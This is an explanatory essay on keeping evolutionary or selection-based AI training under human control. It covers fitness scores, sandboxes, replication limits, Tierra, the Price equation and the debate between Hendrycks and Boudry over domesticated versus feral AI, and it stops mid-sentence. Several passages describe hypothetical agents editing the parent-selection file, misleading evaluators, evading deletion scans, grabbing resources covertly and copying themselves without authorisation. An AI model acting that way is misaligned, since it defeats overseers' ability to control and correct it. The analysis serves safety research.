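# Keeping selection-based AI training safe: human-set fitness, closed episodes, replication limits, sandboxes and held-out tests

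## How selection works and where a designer can limit it

Selection-based training develops AI systems in a way similar to animal breeding. A developer makes many versions of a system, scores each one, copies the best with small changes, and repeats the process with the copies. Each version, called a *variant*, can be a program, a set of model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), or an agent together with its written instructions. After enough rounds, the process can produce designs that no engineer thought of.

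The worry about such methods comes from biology, where natural selection has produced organisms that are very good at surviving and reproducing. Critics fear that selection among AI systems will likewise favour systems that preserve themselves and gain power. One reply is that developers, like breeders, stay in control of selection as long as five constraints hold. First, people set the score. Second, each variant runs in an *episode*, a bounded run after which the developer scores it and resets its surroundings. Third, a *replication limit* fixes who may copy a variant, how often and where. Fourth, the variants run in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep their actions and copies from reaching anything outside it. Fifth, the developer checks the results on a *held-out test*, an evaluation not used in training or in choosing which variants to copy. How much each constraint improves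 safety depends on which part of the selection process it affects.

### What selection needs

Selection needs very little. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

- **Variation.** The members of a population differ in form or behaviour.
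- **Unequal reproduction.** Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and the rates depend on the environment.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. The third requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, not genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would produce that correlation as well as chromosomes do. Applying this to AI, Hendrycks (2023) writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that a new system can inherit traits because developers copied an older one, because it imitates an older one, or because developers built it from scratch with the same training data and architecture. This matters for safety because a rule that stops a variant from copying its own weights does not prevent heredity if the variant's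 notes or outputs are used to train its successors.

Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. So a developer cannot stop selection just by giving every variant plenty of memory and processor time.

A test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes shows how much the outcome of selection can depend on the environment. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them, and mutants that were copied faster took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. Without the chemical, the mutant and the ordinary molecule both doubled in number every minute. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1 minutes.

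### The loop

An evolutionary algorithm turns the three conditions into a computer program. In the genetic algorithm, a common form, each variant is a string of bits that encodes a candidate solution to some problem, such as the coefficients of an equation. The program then works through a loop:

1. **Generate.** It fills a population with differing strings, often at random.
2. **Score.** It evaluates each string with a formula that the designer wrote and records the result, the *fitness score*.
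3. **Choose parents.** It picks strings to copy, favouring those with high scores.
4. **Copy with changes.** It copies the parents, flipping a few bits or joining part of one string to the complementary part of another.
5. **Repeat.** The new strings replace old ones, and the program goes back to scoring.

In a genetic algorithm, the surrounding software copies the strings and fixes both the form a solution can take and the kinds of change that can occur. Ray (1997), in *Genetic Algorithms*, therefore puts the method at the "total control" end of a spectrum and insists that it uses artificial selection, whatever its practitioners call it. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, point out that this central control makes population size trivial to manage, because one main loop handles birth and death together. When robots or bacteria reproduce on their own,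 it can be hard to prevent both extinction and a population explosion.

A variant's fitness score is a number that the designer computes, while its *fitness* is the number of copies or descendants it actually leaves, relative to the others. In the loop above, the two go together because the score alone decides copying, but they can diverge when anything else affects which variants are copied. Suppose a developer copies the ten highest-scoring agents out of a hundred, and the software reads their names from a file that the agents can edit. An agent with a poor score can raise its fitness by writing its own name into the file, and its offspring may inherit the habit. Fitness can also rise for innocent reasons, such as an engineer keeping an extra copy of an agent they enjoy working with.

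Some systems fall in between. Ray (1996), in *Natural Selection*, gives the example of Karl Sims's virtual creatures, simulated bodies that compete in pairs for possession of a block. The scoring rule is fixed, but a creature's score depends on its opponents, which are also evolving. Ray counts this as partly natural selection. A designer who writes a fixed scoring rule may therefore not determine in advance which traits will score well.

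### Tierra: selection without a score

Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, removed the fitness score. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds programs that copy themselves. Ray used a simulated computer partly so that evolving code could not escape as a virus. He wrote the first program by hand. Its 80 instructions measured the program's length, reserved a block of memory, copied the program into it and started the copy running.

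The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Each program got a slice of processor time in turn. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and programs that made errors moved up. Random bit flips supplied the variation, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

The only clear criterion imposed on programs in *Tierra*, according to Ray (1996), was the ability to replicate. This is *fitness by persistence*, in which whatever survives and spreads in its surroundings leaves more copies, without anyone assigning it a score. *Creativity in Evolution* places Tierra in a line of such models going back to 1957, in which competition for a limited resource such as memory or processor time determines what survives.

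Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind needed only a single flipped bit. Tierran programs locate parts of their own code by matching short patterns, and the flip changed the pattern that marked the copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra protected a program's memory only against overwriting, so they could read and run the copying routine of any complete program nearby. When conditions favoured small programs, the parasites outcompeted these hosts. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls to the missing routine failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered.

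Some programs with 79 instructions then resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters with 27 instructions followed, which sat between two such neighbours and captured control as it passed between them.

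Tierra was a small system, and Ray's settings influenced what evolved in it. Giving every program an equal slice of processor time favours short programs. When he made the slice proportional to length, programs in long runs eventually grew from around 80 instructions to between 400 and 800. The parasites also depended on his decision to let programs run each other's code. His results show that exploitation can arise quickly, without anyone selecting for it, from an ancestor designed only to replicate, but they don't prove that it arises wherever programs copy themselves.

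Ray attributes the difference between Tierra and a genetic algorithm to which entity does the replicating, because that entity determines the fitness function. In a genetic algorithm the designer's software does the replicating, while in Tierra the evolving programs copied themselves. Ray also acknowledges a drawback of this freedom, quoting the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own criteria would be of little use for human purposes, since those criteria might diverge from ours.

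### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, makes the role of copying exact. It gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

**change in mean z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ s (z′ − z)**

Here z is a variant's trait value, f is the number of copies it leaves, and f̄ is the average number of copies across the population. The first term, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes in the trait during copying. In it, z′ is the average trait value among a variant's offspring, and s is the variant's share of the population after selection but before those changes.

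Suppose a population has two equally common variants with trait values 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5. The first leaves one exact copy and the second leaves three. The average is two copies, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between relative fitness and trait value is the average of their product, (0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 1) / 2 = 0.75, minus the product of their averages, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The mean therefore rises by 0.25, to 0.75. Counting the copies gives the same mean, since three of the four have trait value 1.

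Now suppose the designer scored both variants equally and meant each to leave two copies, but the second gained a copy at the first one's expense by some route outside the scoring. The mean still rises to 0.75, because each f is the number of copies a variant actually leaves, regardless of what the designer intended.

The trait can also be fitness itself. With exact copying, the average number of copies then rises by the variance in f divided by its mean. In the example, the variance is 1 and the mean is 2, so average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. When nothing interferes, then, selection raises the rate at which variants get copied. It raises the score only to the extent that the score determines which variants get copied.

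Inexact copying adds the second term. If one in ten offspring of the second variant loses the trait, the term equals 0.75 × (−0.1), or −0.075, and the mean ends at 0.675. The term is small in most breeding but could be very large in AI. Harris models systems that design their own successors while people decide which systems receive computing resources, and a successor may have little in common with its parent. In his simplest example, each system produces exactly one successor, so no selection occurs, and fitness can change in any way, including falling to zero. Limits on scoring or on the number of copies do not directly restrict these changes between parent and successor.

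### Why persistence favours self-preservation

Suppose the trait in the equation is a tendency to avoid deletion. Where copying depends on persistence, a deleted variant leaves no further copies while a surviving one may keep leaving them, so the covariance is usually positive and the tendency spreads. This can happen without any variant wanting to survive, as long as some behaviour makes deletion less likely and successors inherit it. Hendrycks expects competition to create these conditions in AI.

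The argument applies most directly to a *lineage*, meaning a variant and all its descendants. Selection can preserve a lineage without producing long-lived individuals. Once Tierra's memory first filled up, most programs reproduced once and then died, and selection favoured those that could copy themselves with less processor time. An AI lineage could also persist by copying itself quickly and with little computation, even if no member resists being switched off.

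In a breeder's loop, by contrast, if the score alone decides copying, a variant that would resist deletion leaves as many copies as an equally scoring variant that wouldn't. The covariance between resistance to deletion and number of copies is then zero, unless resistance happens to go along with a higher score. Human-set scores, closed episodes, replication limits and sandboxes are meant to keep that covariance at zero, and held-out tests are meant to detect unwanted traits that have spread anyway. Each constraint rests on an assumption, and if the assumption fails there can be a *leak*, a route by which selection rewards a trait that the designer meant to leave unrewarded.

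| Constraint | Where it acts in the loop | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-set fitness score | Scoring and choosing parents | Nothing except the score affects how many copies a variant leaves |
| Closed episodes | The end of each scoring run | The reset is complete, so nothing a variant did earlier affects later scores or copying |
| Replication limits | Copying with changes | Only the developer's software can make copies, and traits have no other way into successors |
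| Sandbox | Wherever variants run, above all during scoring | Variants cannot reach the scoring and copying software or any computer outside |
| Held-out tests | Outside the loop, on variants that it has produced | The results never influence training or the choice of parents, and the test can reveal the unwanted trait |

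## The argument that human-controlled breeding stays safe

Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether AI development as a whole resembles human-controlled breeding. People have controlled the breeding of dogs and cattle for thousands of years, and much of the dispute is about how far that experience applies to AI systems, which developers select for intelligence.

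### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks reasons from three premises:

1. **AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.** AI systems differ from one another, some spread more widely than others, and new systems resemble earlier ones.
2. **Competition makes selection strong.** Companies and governments adopt the most effective systems in order to beat their rivals, so safety measures have less influence on which systems spread.
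3. **Selection tends to favour selfish systems.** Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated dealings, and Hendrycks doubts that these will protect people from AI.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but he expects others to build selfish ones that outcompete them.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. This broad definition covers an AI that leaves people jobless by automating their work. In one example, a company runs two AIs. Operators can easily switch one off, but the other is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would cause trouble. The entangled AI is more likely to stay in use and leave successors. In another example, an agent told never to break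 the law competes with an agent told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally perform better, and companies copy what performs well.

Hendrycks uses the history of AI to support the premise about competition. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs perform better and handle more kinds of tasks, but engineers can't inspect their reasoning in the same way. This history shows that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will accept disobedience, because most customers would count that as poor performance.

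In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the obvious reply that people are doing the selecting. He declines to separate artificial from natural selection. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices carry out natural selection even when they would prefer something safer. He adds that an agent that understands its situation can behave well during testing, and that people who depend on an agent may be unable to withdraw it. In his view, anyone who calls natural selection negligible in AI has to show that adaptation will be slow, there will be few different agents, and competition will be weak.

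### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that one can infer from this which traits will evolve. Their main objection is that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose.

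They separate the two meanings using "Darwinian spaces", a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It places evolving populations on several scales, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes when a design changes slightly, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Many others are marginal. Most computer viruses, for example, replicate without any source of variation, and an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without reproducing.

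Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a marginal case of evolution in several respects. Developers borrow ideas from each other, which tangles the lines of descent, and they sometimes replace a whole design where biological evolution would change it gradually. More importantly, engineers partly foresee what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep. That choice matters most, because it will make even random changes add up to something the engineers want.

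The argument depends mainly on who does the selecting, because mixed lines of descent are less reassuring than human choice. Bacteria also take genes from distant lineages, which is one way they acquire resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports a worry that a language model could do something similar, by working out what it needs to replicate and then finding and adding the code to do it. Such borrowing departs from the textbook account of evolution, but it doesn't make evolution any slower or safer.

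Biologists most often define domestication as human control over reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals escape and choose their own mates. The difference is one of degree, and many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated because the great majority choose their own mates.

Dogs are the model case for human-controlled breeding. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Dog breeding met all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it selected against selfishness. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. A developer who uses a genetic algorithm is still a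 breeder, because people start, alter and stop the process.

They claim only that selection under human control need not produce selfishness, and they say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing while keeping full control of their reproduction. A person could therefore accept their claim and still think that human-controlled breeding will produce dangerous systems.

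Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition must push selection towards selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished unsafe companies. Nuclear power became safer too. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its workings are more opaque, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness. The example of animal breeding cannot show whether rival developers will leave each other room to select for safety, because that depends on the developers' incentives.

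Their answer to the problem of deception is less complete. An AI that understands what its breeders want might hide its selfishness to avoid being weeded out. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would have to be selfish already to have this motive, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. They add that, for the account to be Darwinian, deceptive selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively. But they agree that a selfish AI that was aware of its situation would be expected to subvert its own domestication. Their argument is about whether selfishness would arise through gradual selection, so it offers little reassurance if selfishness arises in some other way.

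One such way is *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that capable systems will seek self-preservation and power because these help with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says the hypothesis rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Boudry and Friederich make their largest concession about AI systems that go feral. If systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for processor time and money, the two would expect the traits that Hendrycks fears. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots in a walled park fighting for control of a factory, where the winners print their offspring. But an intelligent system that escaped human control might avoid blind selection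 by planning its own successors, with its foresight replacing the breeder's. That would not protect people if the system's plans conflicted with theirs.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish *breeder scenarios*, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises from open surroundings. The distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral animals. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem scenario.

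Müller and his co-authors doubt that people can count on remaining the breeders, partly because incomplete control favours whatever escapes it. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, any imperfect control over the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that enable escape.

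This can happen quickly. Suppose a company scans its computers for agents that copy themselves without permission. The scan deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies, but only half of the copies of a variant that is harder to recognise. If there are 10,000 ordinary copies and 10 of the variant, 100 and 5 remain after the scan. The variant's share has risen from 0.1 per cent to almost 5 per cent. If all the survivors then multiply at the same rate, a second scan raises that share to about 71 per cent.

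The result depends on the survivors copying themselves and on their copies inheriting whatever saved them. In a loop where only the developer's software makes copies, evading a scan does not help an agent reproduce unless the developer breeds from the agents that pass, and then the outcome depends on which mistakes the scan makes. Incomplete control can also work if it shrinks a population faster than resistant variants arise. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. The claim that imperfect control defeats itself is therefore strongest for systems that already replicate on their own and needs more argument for systems that people still breed.

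The other reason concerns what breeders select for. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait affects a farmer's control over which animals or plants reproduce. AI developers select for cognitive ability. If greater ability also makes a system better at deceiving people or escaping, each round of successful breeding weakens the developers' control.

Breeders call this kind of side effect a *correlated response*, a change in a trait nobody selected for, caused by its statistical link to the selected trait. For example, choosing the most productive hens can also favour birds that attack their cage mates. An aggressive hen can't change the breeding programme, but an AI system that could mislead its evaluators might affect which systems they copy next, and so help the trait spread further.

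Müller and his co-authors think an AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. They also argue that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

### Boudry's commentary and the reply

Boudry answered in a July 2026 PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which condenses his earlier online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks the three authors exaggerate how close it is.

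Their disagreement about the present centres on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Müller and his co-authors treat such methods as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks, which test programming skill, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He is right that this makes it a breeder's system. But the system also uses programming skill to produce new versions, so its breeders, unlike farmers breeding cows for milk, are selecting for a skill that helps create the next generation.

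Boudry rejects the claim that greater ability makes AI harder to control. He notes that chess programs have improved for decades and now far outplay every grandmaster, yet are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or come from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that narrow ability can grow without weakening control, since nothing a program learns about chess helps it to mislead its operators. But Boudry and Friederich describe chess programs as having no awareness of what they are or how people trained them, and they report that developers are widely expected to build systems with such awareness because it makes them more powerful. The example is therefore weak evidence about the systems that worry Müller and his co-authors.

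The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can download, modify and copy the model. Müller and his co-authors say that this resembles ecology more than farming. A company may select for obedience, while the platforms and users who adapt its model select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced the crops and breeds of medieval Europe, and their varied tastes made it less likely that every lineage would converge on the same traits.

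This is a reasonable point about the origins of selfishness, but it is less useful for safety. Boudry accepts that bad actors may breed AI systems for offensive purposes, and he attributes the harm to the people who do so. Whether the selection was blind hardly matters to anyone harmed by a model that criminals have bred to evade detection. Breeding for evasion also selects directly for a trait that would help a lineage persist if it escaped its breeders.

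Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. They have learned from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it will declare its love in a romance. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces a model's chance of having successors. In *Reply to Boudry*, published with the commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that the effects of deception matter more than its origin. They write that deception gives a system leverage over people, especially if the system can also act on its own, and that this leverage could help it gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

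In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry continued the exchange by comparing a deployed language model with a moth that has deceptive wing markings. The moth has no idea what it is doing, but its markings affect how many copies of its genes survive. A deployed model is different, he argues, because its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true after deployment, but selection-based training happens before it. If a coding agent gets a high score by misleading its evaluator and the developer copies it for that score, the deception has increased the number of copies, just as the moth's markings do. Boudry's argument therefore applies poorly to the training methods that most resemble breeding.

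Retraining doesn't fully solve the problem either, since it reduces only the deception that developers notice. Müller and his co-authors make a related point in their reply, saying that evaluation of increasingly complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". They mean that people will judge systems by their behaviour without understanding how they work inside, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replies that dog breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing of genes. Yet he and Friederich mention crops that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, as often happened with potatoes. Breeders could discard a bad variety after a few people fell ill. Finding failures only after they happen is acceptable when the failures are small, but Müller and his co-authors doubt that AI failures will be small.

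In their reply, Müller and his co-authors also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they make a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible. This is their strongest evidence, because by Boudry's own definition domestication lasts only as long as people control reproduction. If systems can copy themselves, people's control depends partly on how well they confine them, and no longer only on the systems' inability to copy themselves. Copying itself in an experiment does not make a system feral, since a feral population would also have to keep running, keep varying and withstand attempts to remove it.

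Müller and his co-authors also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of giving up a technology. He blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power, although he allows that truly catastrophic risks may call for a special rule. Both arguments are about how to act under uncertainty and provide no evidence about how likely selfish AI is to evolve.

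The same holds for their quarrel over the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and his co-authors had used in their warning. Boudry took it to mean that AI systems are nearly ready to spread as the coronavirus did, and he objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals. Müller and his co-authors replied that they had meant instead that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly.

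### What dogs and livestock can establish

Meek and obedient dog breeds show that Lewontin's conditions do not always lead to selfishness. Hendrycks therefore needs his premise about competition to show that human selectors will not favour obedience, or will fail to get it. That premise is empirical. So is the premise that selection favours selfish systems, because the Price equation applies to whatever traits are actually associated with leaving more copies. If obedient systems sell better and developers can recognise them, selection favours obedience.

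Nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than humans, so dog breeding doesn't show that breeders would keep control of one. Dogs also don't know why breeders keep some puppies and not others, so a dog that is gentle in the breeder's yard will usually be gentle elsewhere. But an advanced AI system that can recognise a test might behave differently outside it. Its developers would then be selecting for good behaviour in tests, which could become a less reliable sign of good behaviour elsewhere as the system grew more capable.

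Most house cats choose their own mates, even though they live among people and are far less intelligent. Their owners lack control because the cats can go out and meet other cats. People can therefore lose control of an animal's reproduction because it has the opportunity to breed freely, not only because it is intelligent. A developer who restricts where AI systems run and who can copy them removes that opportunity, without having to settle how intelligence relates to a desire for power.

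Developers could also measure the link between ability and controllability. They could record how often each variant in a selection experiment tries to avoid shutdown, mislead its evaluators or make copies of itself, and compare this with its benchmark score. A correlation near zero across many generations would support Boudry, while a positive one would support Müller and his co-authors. Such measurements would be better evidence than the examples of chess programs and cattle, but neither result would settle the question for much more capable systems, and a variant that could recognise the experiment might distort the results.

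### Thresholds for evolvability

The two sides agree that blind evolution of AI systems in the wild is dangerous and that control of reproduction is decisive. Müller and his co-authors want that control to be centralised, absolute and complete. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, although he thinks it plausible that some will eventually be released anyway, accidentally or deliberately.

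They differ more about what would follow. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. He acknowledges as an exception that humans exterminated several species of large animals after the last ice age began to wane. That contest was between a highly intelligent species and less intelligent ones, so it may be the closest precedent for what people fear from AI. Boudry answers that feral AI systems would also have to compete with domesticated ones working for people. His answer depends on the domesticated systems being at least as capable as the feral ones and staying obedient.

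If the danger lies in passing from breeding to ecology, regulators need some way to tell when a system is getting close. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that asks whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. It would examine five properties:

- **Replication:** whether the system can create copies or new instances of itself without people.
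- **Heredity:** whether prompts, memories, tools, code or learned changes to a model persist in its successors.
- **Variation:** whether it can rewrite, retrain or merge its components.
- **Selection:** whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or evasion of controls affect which versions persist.
- **Access:** whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution.

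Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent revise its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, without resetting its environment. Anyone who assesses only the underlying model could miss these changes, because part of what the agent passes on lies outside the model's weights. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges, much as a breeder keeps a pedigree. They would also tie release to fixed conditions. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and the developer would have to test in advance that the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

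These conditions are specific enough for an auditor to check, but the letter doesn't say how much of each property should trigger controls. An ordinary genetic algorithm already has heredity, variation and selection, but few people would want to regulate one that tunes the coefficients of an equation. Such an algorithm can't replicate on its own or access anything outside the program. A threshold that treated all five properties alike would therefore flag many harmless systems, while one based on replication and access would better match the distinction both sides make between breeding and going feral.

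## What a human-set fitness score selects besides the score

Limits on replication and access let people control which systems reproduce, but a developer who controls every copy and chooses parents strictly by fitness score can still end up with traits that nobody wanted. Sometimes an unwanted trait increases as a correlated response to selection on the score. In other cases the trait itself raises the score, as when an agent misleads the person who grades its work.

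### How an unscored trait rises

Animal breeders can predict the side effects of selection with the multivariate breeder's equation:

**response = G × β**

The response lists how far the average of each trait moves in one generation. β lists the *selection gradients*, one per trait. Each gradient measures how strongly its trait affects relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation, with the variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between pairs of traits in the other entries. If two traits have a nonzero covariance, selecting on one also moves the other.

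Suppose a population of coding agents varies in two traits: task score, which is the share of programming problems an agent solves, and resource-grabbing, which is the processor time it takes beyond its allotment. The two might be correlated because an agent with extra time can make more attempts at each problem. Suppose also that each trait has a variance of 1, agents pass both on exactly, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The matrix G then has 1s on the diagonal and 0.3 off the diagonal.

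The developer keeps the top 20 per cent of agents by task score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average score in this group is 1.40 standard deviations above the population mean, a figure that breeders call the selection intensity. Resource-grabbing has no effect of its own on which agents the developer copies, so β is (1.40, 0). The equation gives:

- **Task score:** 1 × 1.40 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.40
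- **Resource-grabbing:** 0.3 × 1.40 + 1 × 0 = 0.42

Resource-grabbing therefore rises by 0.42 standard deviations in one generation, although the developer never looked at it and copied agents based only on their scores. This rise is the covariance term of the Price equation. If each round of copying restored the original variation and correlation, ten generations would raise the average by 4.2 standard deviations. Only about one in 75,000 agents in the original population grabbed more than a typical agent would by then.

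Weaker selection only delays the problem. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give the classical formula for a single trait, in which the response equals selection intensity times accuracy of selection times genetic standard deviation. A developer who keeps the top half of the agents lowers the intensity to 0.80, so task score rises by 0.80 and resource-grabbing by 0.24. A noisy benchmark lowers the accuracy, which slows the increase in both traits by the same proportion. In every case the population gains 0.3 units of resource-grabbing for each unit of task score.

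### Holding a measured trait still

If the developer can measure resource-grabbing, they can easily avoid selecting for it by ranking agents on a *restricted index*, a weighted sum of traits with weights chosen so that selection leaves the average of one trait unchanged. In the example, the index is task score minus 0.3 times resource-grabbing. Its covariance with resource-grabbing is 0.3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0, so keeping the top 20 per cent of agents by this index does not change average resource-grabbing.

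The restriction reduces the gain in task score only slightly. The index has a variance of 0.91 and a standard deviation of about 0.954, and its covariance with task score is also 0.91. Task score therefore rises by 1.40 × 0.91 / 0.954, or about 1.34 standard deviations, which is 95 per cent of the unrestricted gain. In general, with two such traits, developers keep √(1 − r²) of the gain, where r is the correlation between the traits. They keep 80 per cent at a correlation of 0.6 and 44 per cent at 0.9. If the ability to escape control were closely tied to general ability, as Müller and his co-authors fear, developers would lose much of their progress by keeping it constant.

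The developer also has to know the correlation to set the index's weights correctly. In *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) describe a quail experiment in which breeders selected on each bird's own growth and on its effect on its cage mates. The programme did much better than ordinary selection but fell short of the predicted gain, most likely because of errors in the estimated variances and covariances. Selection also changes these quantities. In the example of the agents, if the correlation grew to 0.5 while the developer still used a weight of 0.3, resource-grabbing would again rise, by about 0.31 standard deviations a generation. The developer would have to keep measuring both traits and recalculating the weights.

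A restricted index can't be relied on to control a trait that nobody measures. Suppose some resource-grabbing appears in the logs and some is covert, each kind has a correlation of 0.3 with task score, and the developer restricts the visible kind. If the two kinds have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, covert grabbing still rises by 0.22 a generation, compared with 0.42 without the restriction. If agents that use one method have less need of the other, the correlation might be −0.5. Covert grabbing then rises by 0.66 a generation, faster than it would without the restriction.

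### Selecting hens and selecting cages

Poultry breeding shows that an unmeasured trait can do serious harm even when people fully control reproduction. Hens that live together peck one another, sometimes to death, so egg producers commonly trim beaks and dim the lights. A breeder who scores each hen only by her own eggs does not measure how that hen affects the others.

Ellen and colleagues divide a hen's genetic merit into a direct breeding value, her heritable effect on her own record, and a social breeding value, her heritable effect on the record of each cage mate. In a cage of n birds:

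**total breeding value = direct value + (n − 1) × social value**

Suppose a hen's genes add ten eggs to her own output but reduce the output of each of her 11 cage mates by one. She may look like the best layer in the cage, yet her genes lower the cage's total by one egg. If the covariance between genes' direct effects on an individual and their social effects on its group mates is negative enough, breeding from the best individuals makes the whole population worse. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment with flour beetles in which individual selection for larger populations produced a smaller population in the next generation.

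The poultry geneticist William Muir scored whole cages instead of individual hens. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982 with White Leghorns, in which he housed each sire family (the offspring of one father) together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. The breeders did not trim the hens' beaks. Annual mortality in these cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. Muir and colleagues add that eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, and that by the end the hens in groups died no more often than hens living alone.

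A companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a comparison between the group-selected line, an unselected control line from the same stock, and a commercial strain. The researchers kept each stock both in single-bird cages and in cages of twelve. The mortality figures from the cages of twelve, which Muir and colleagues give for hens at 58 weeks of age, differ greatly:

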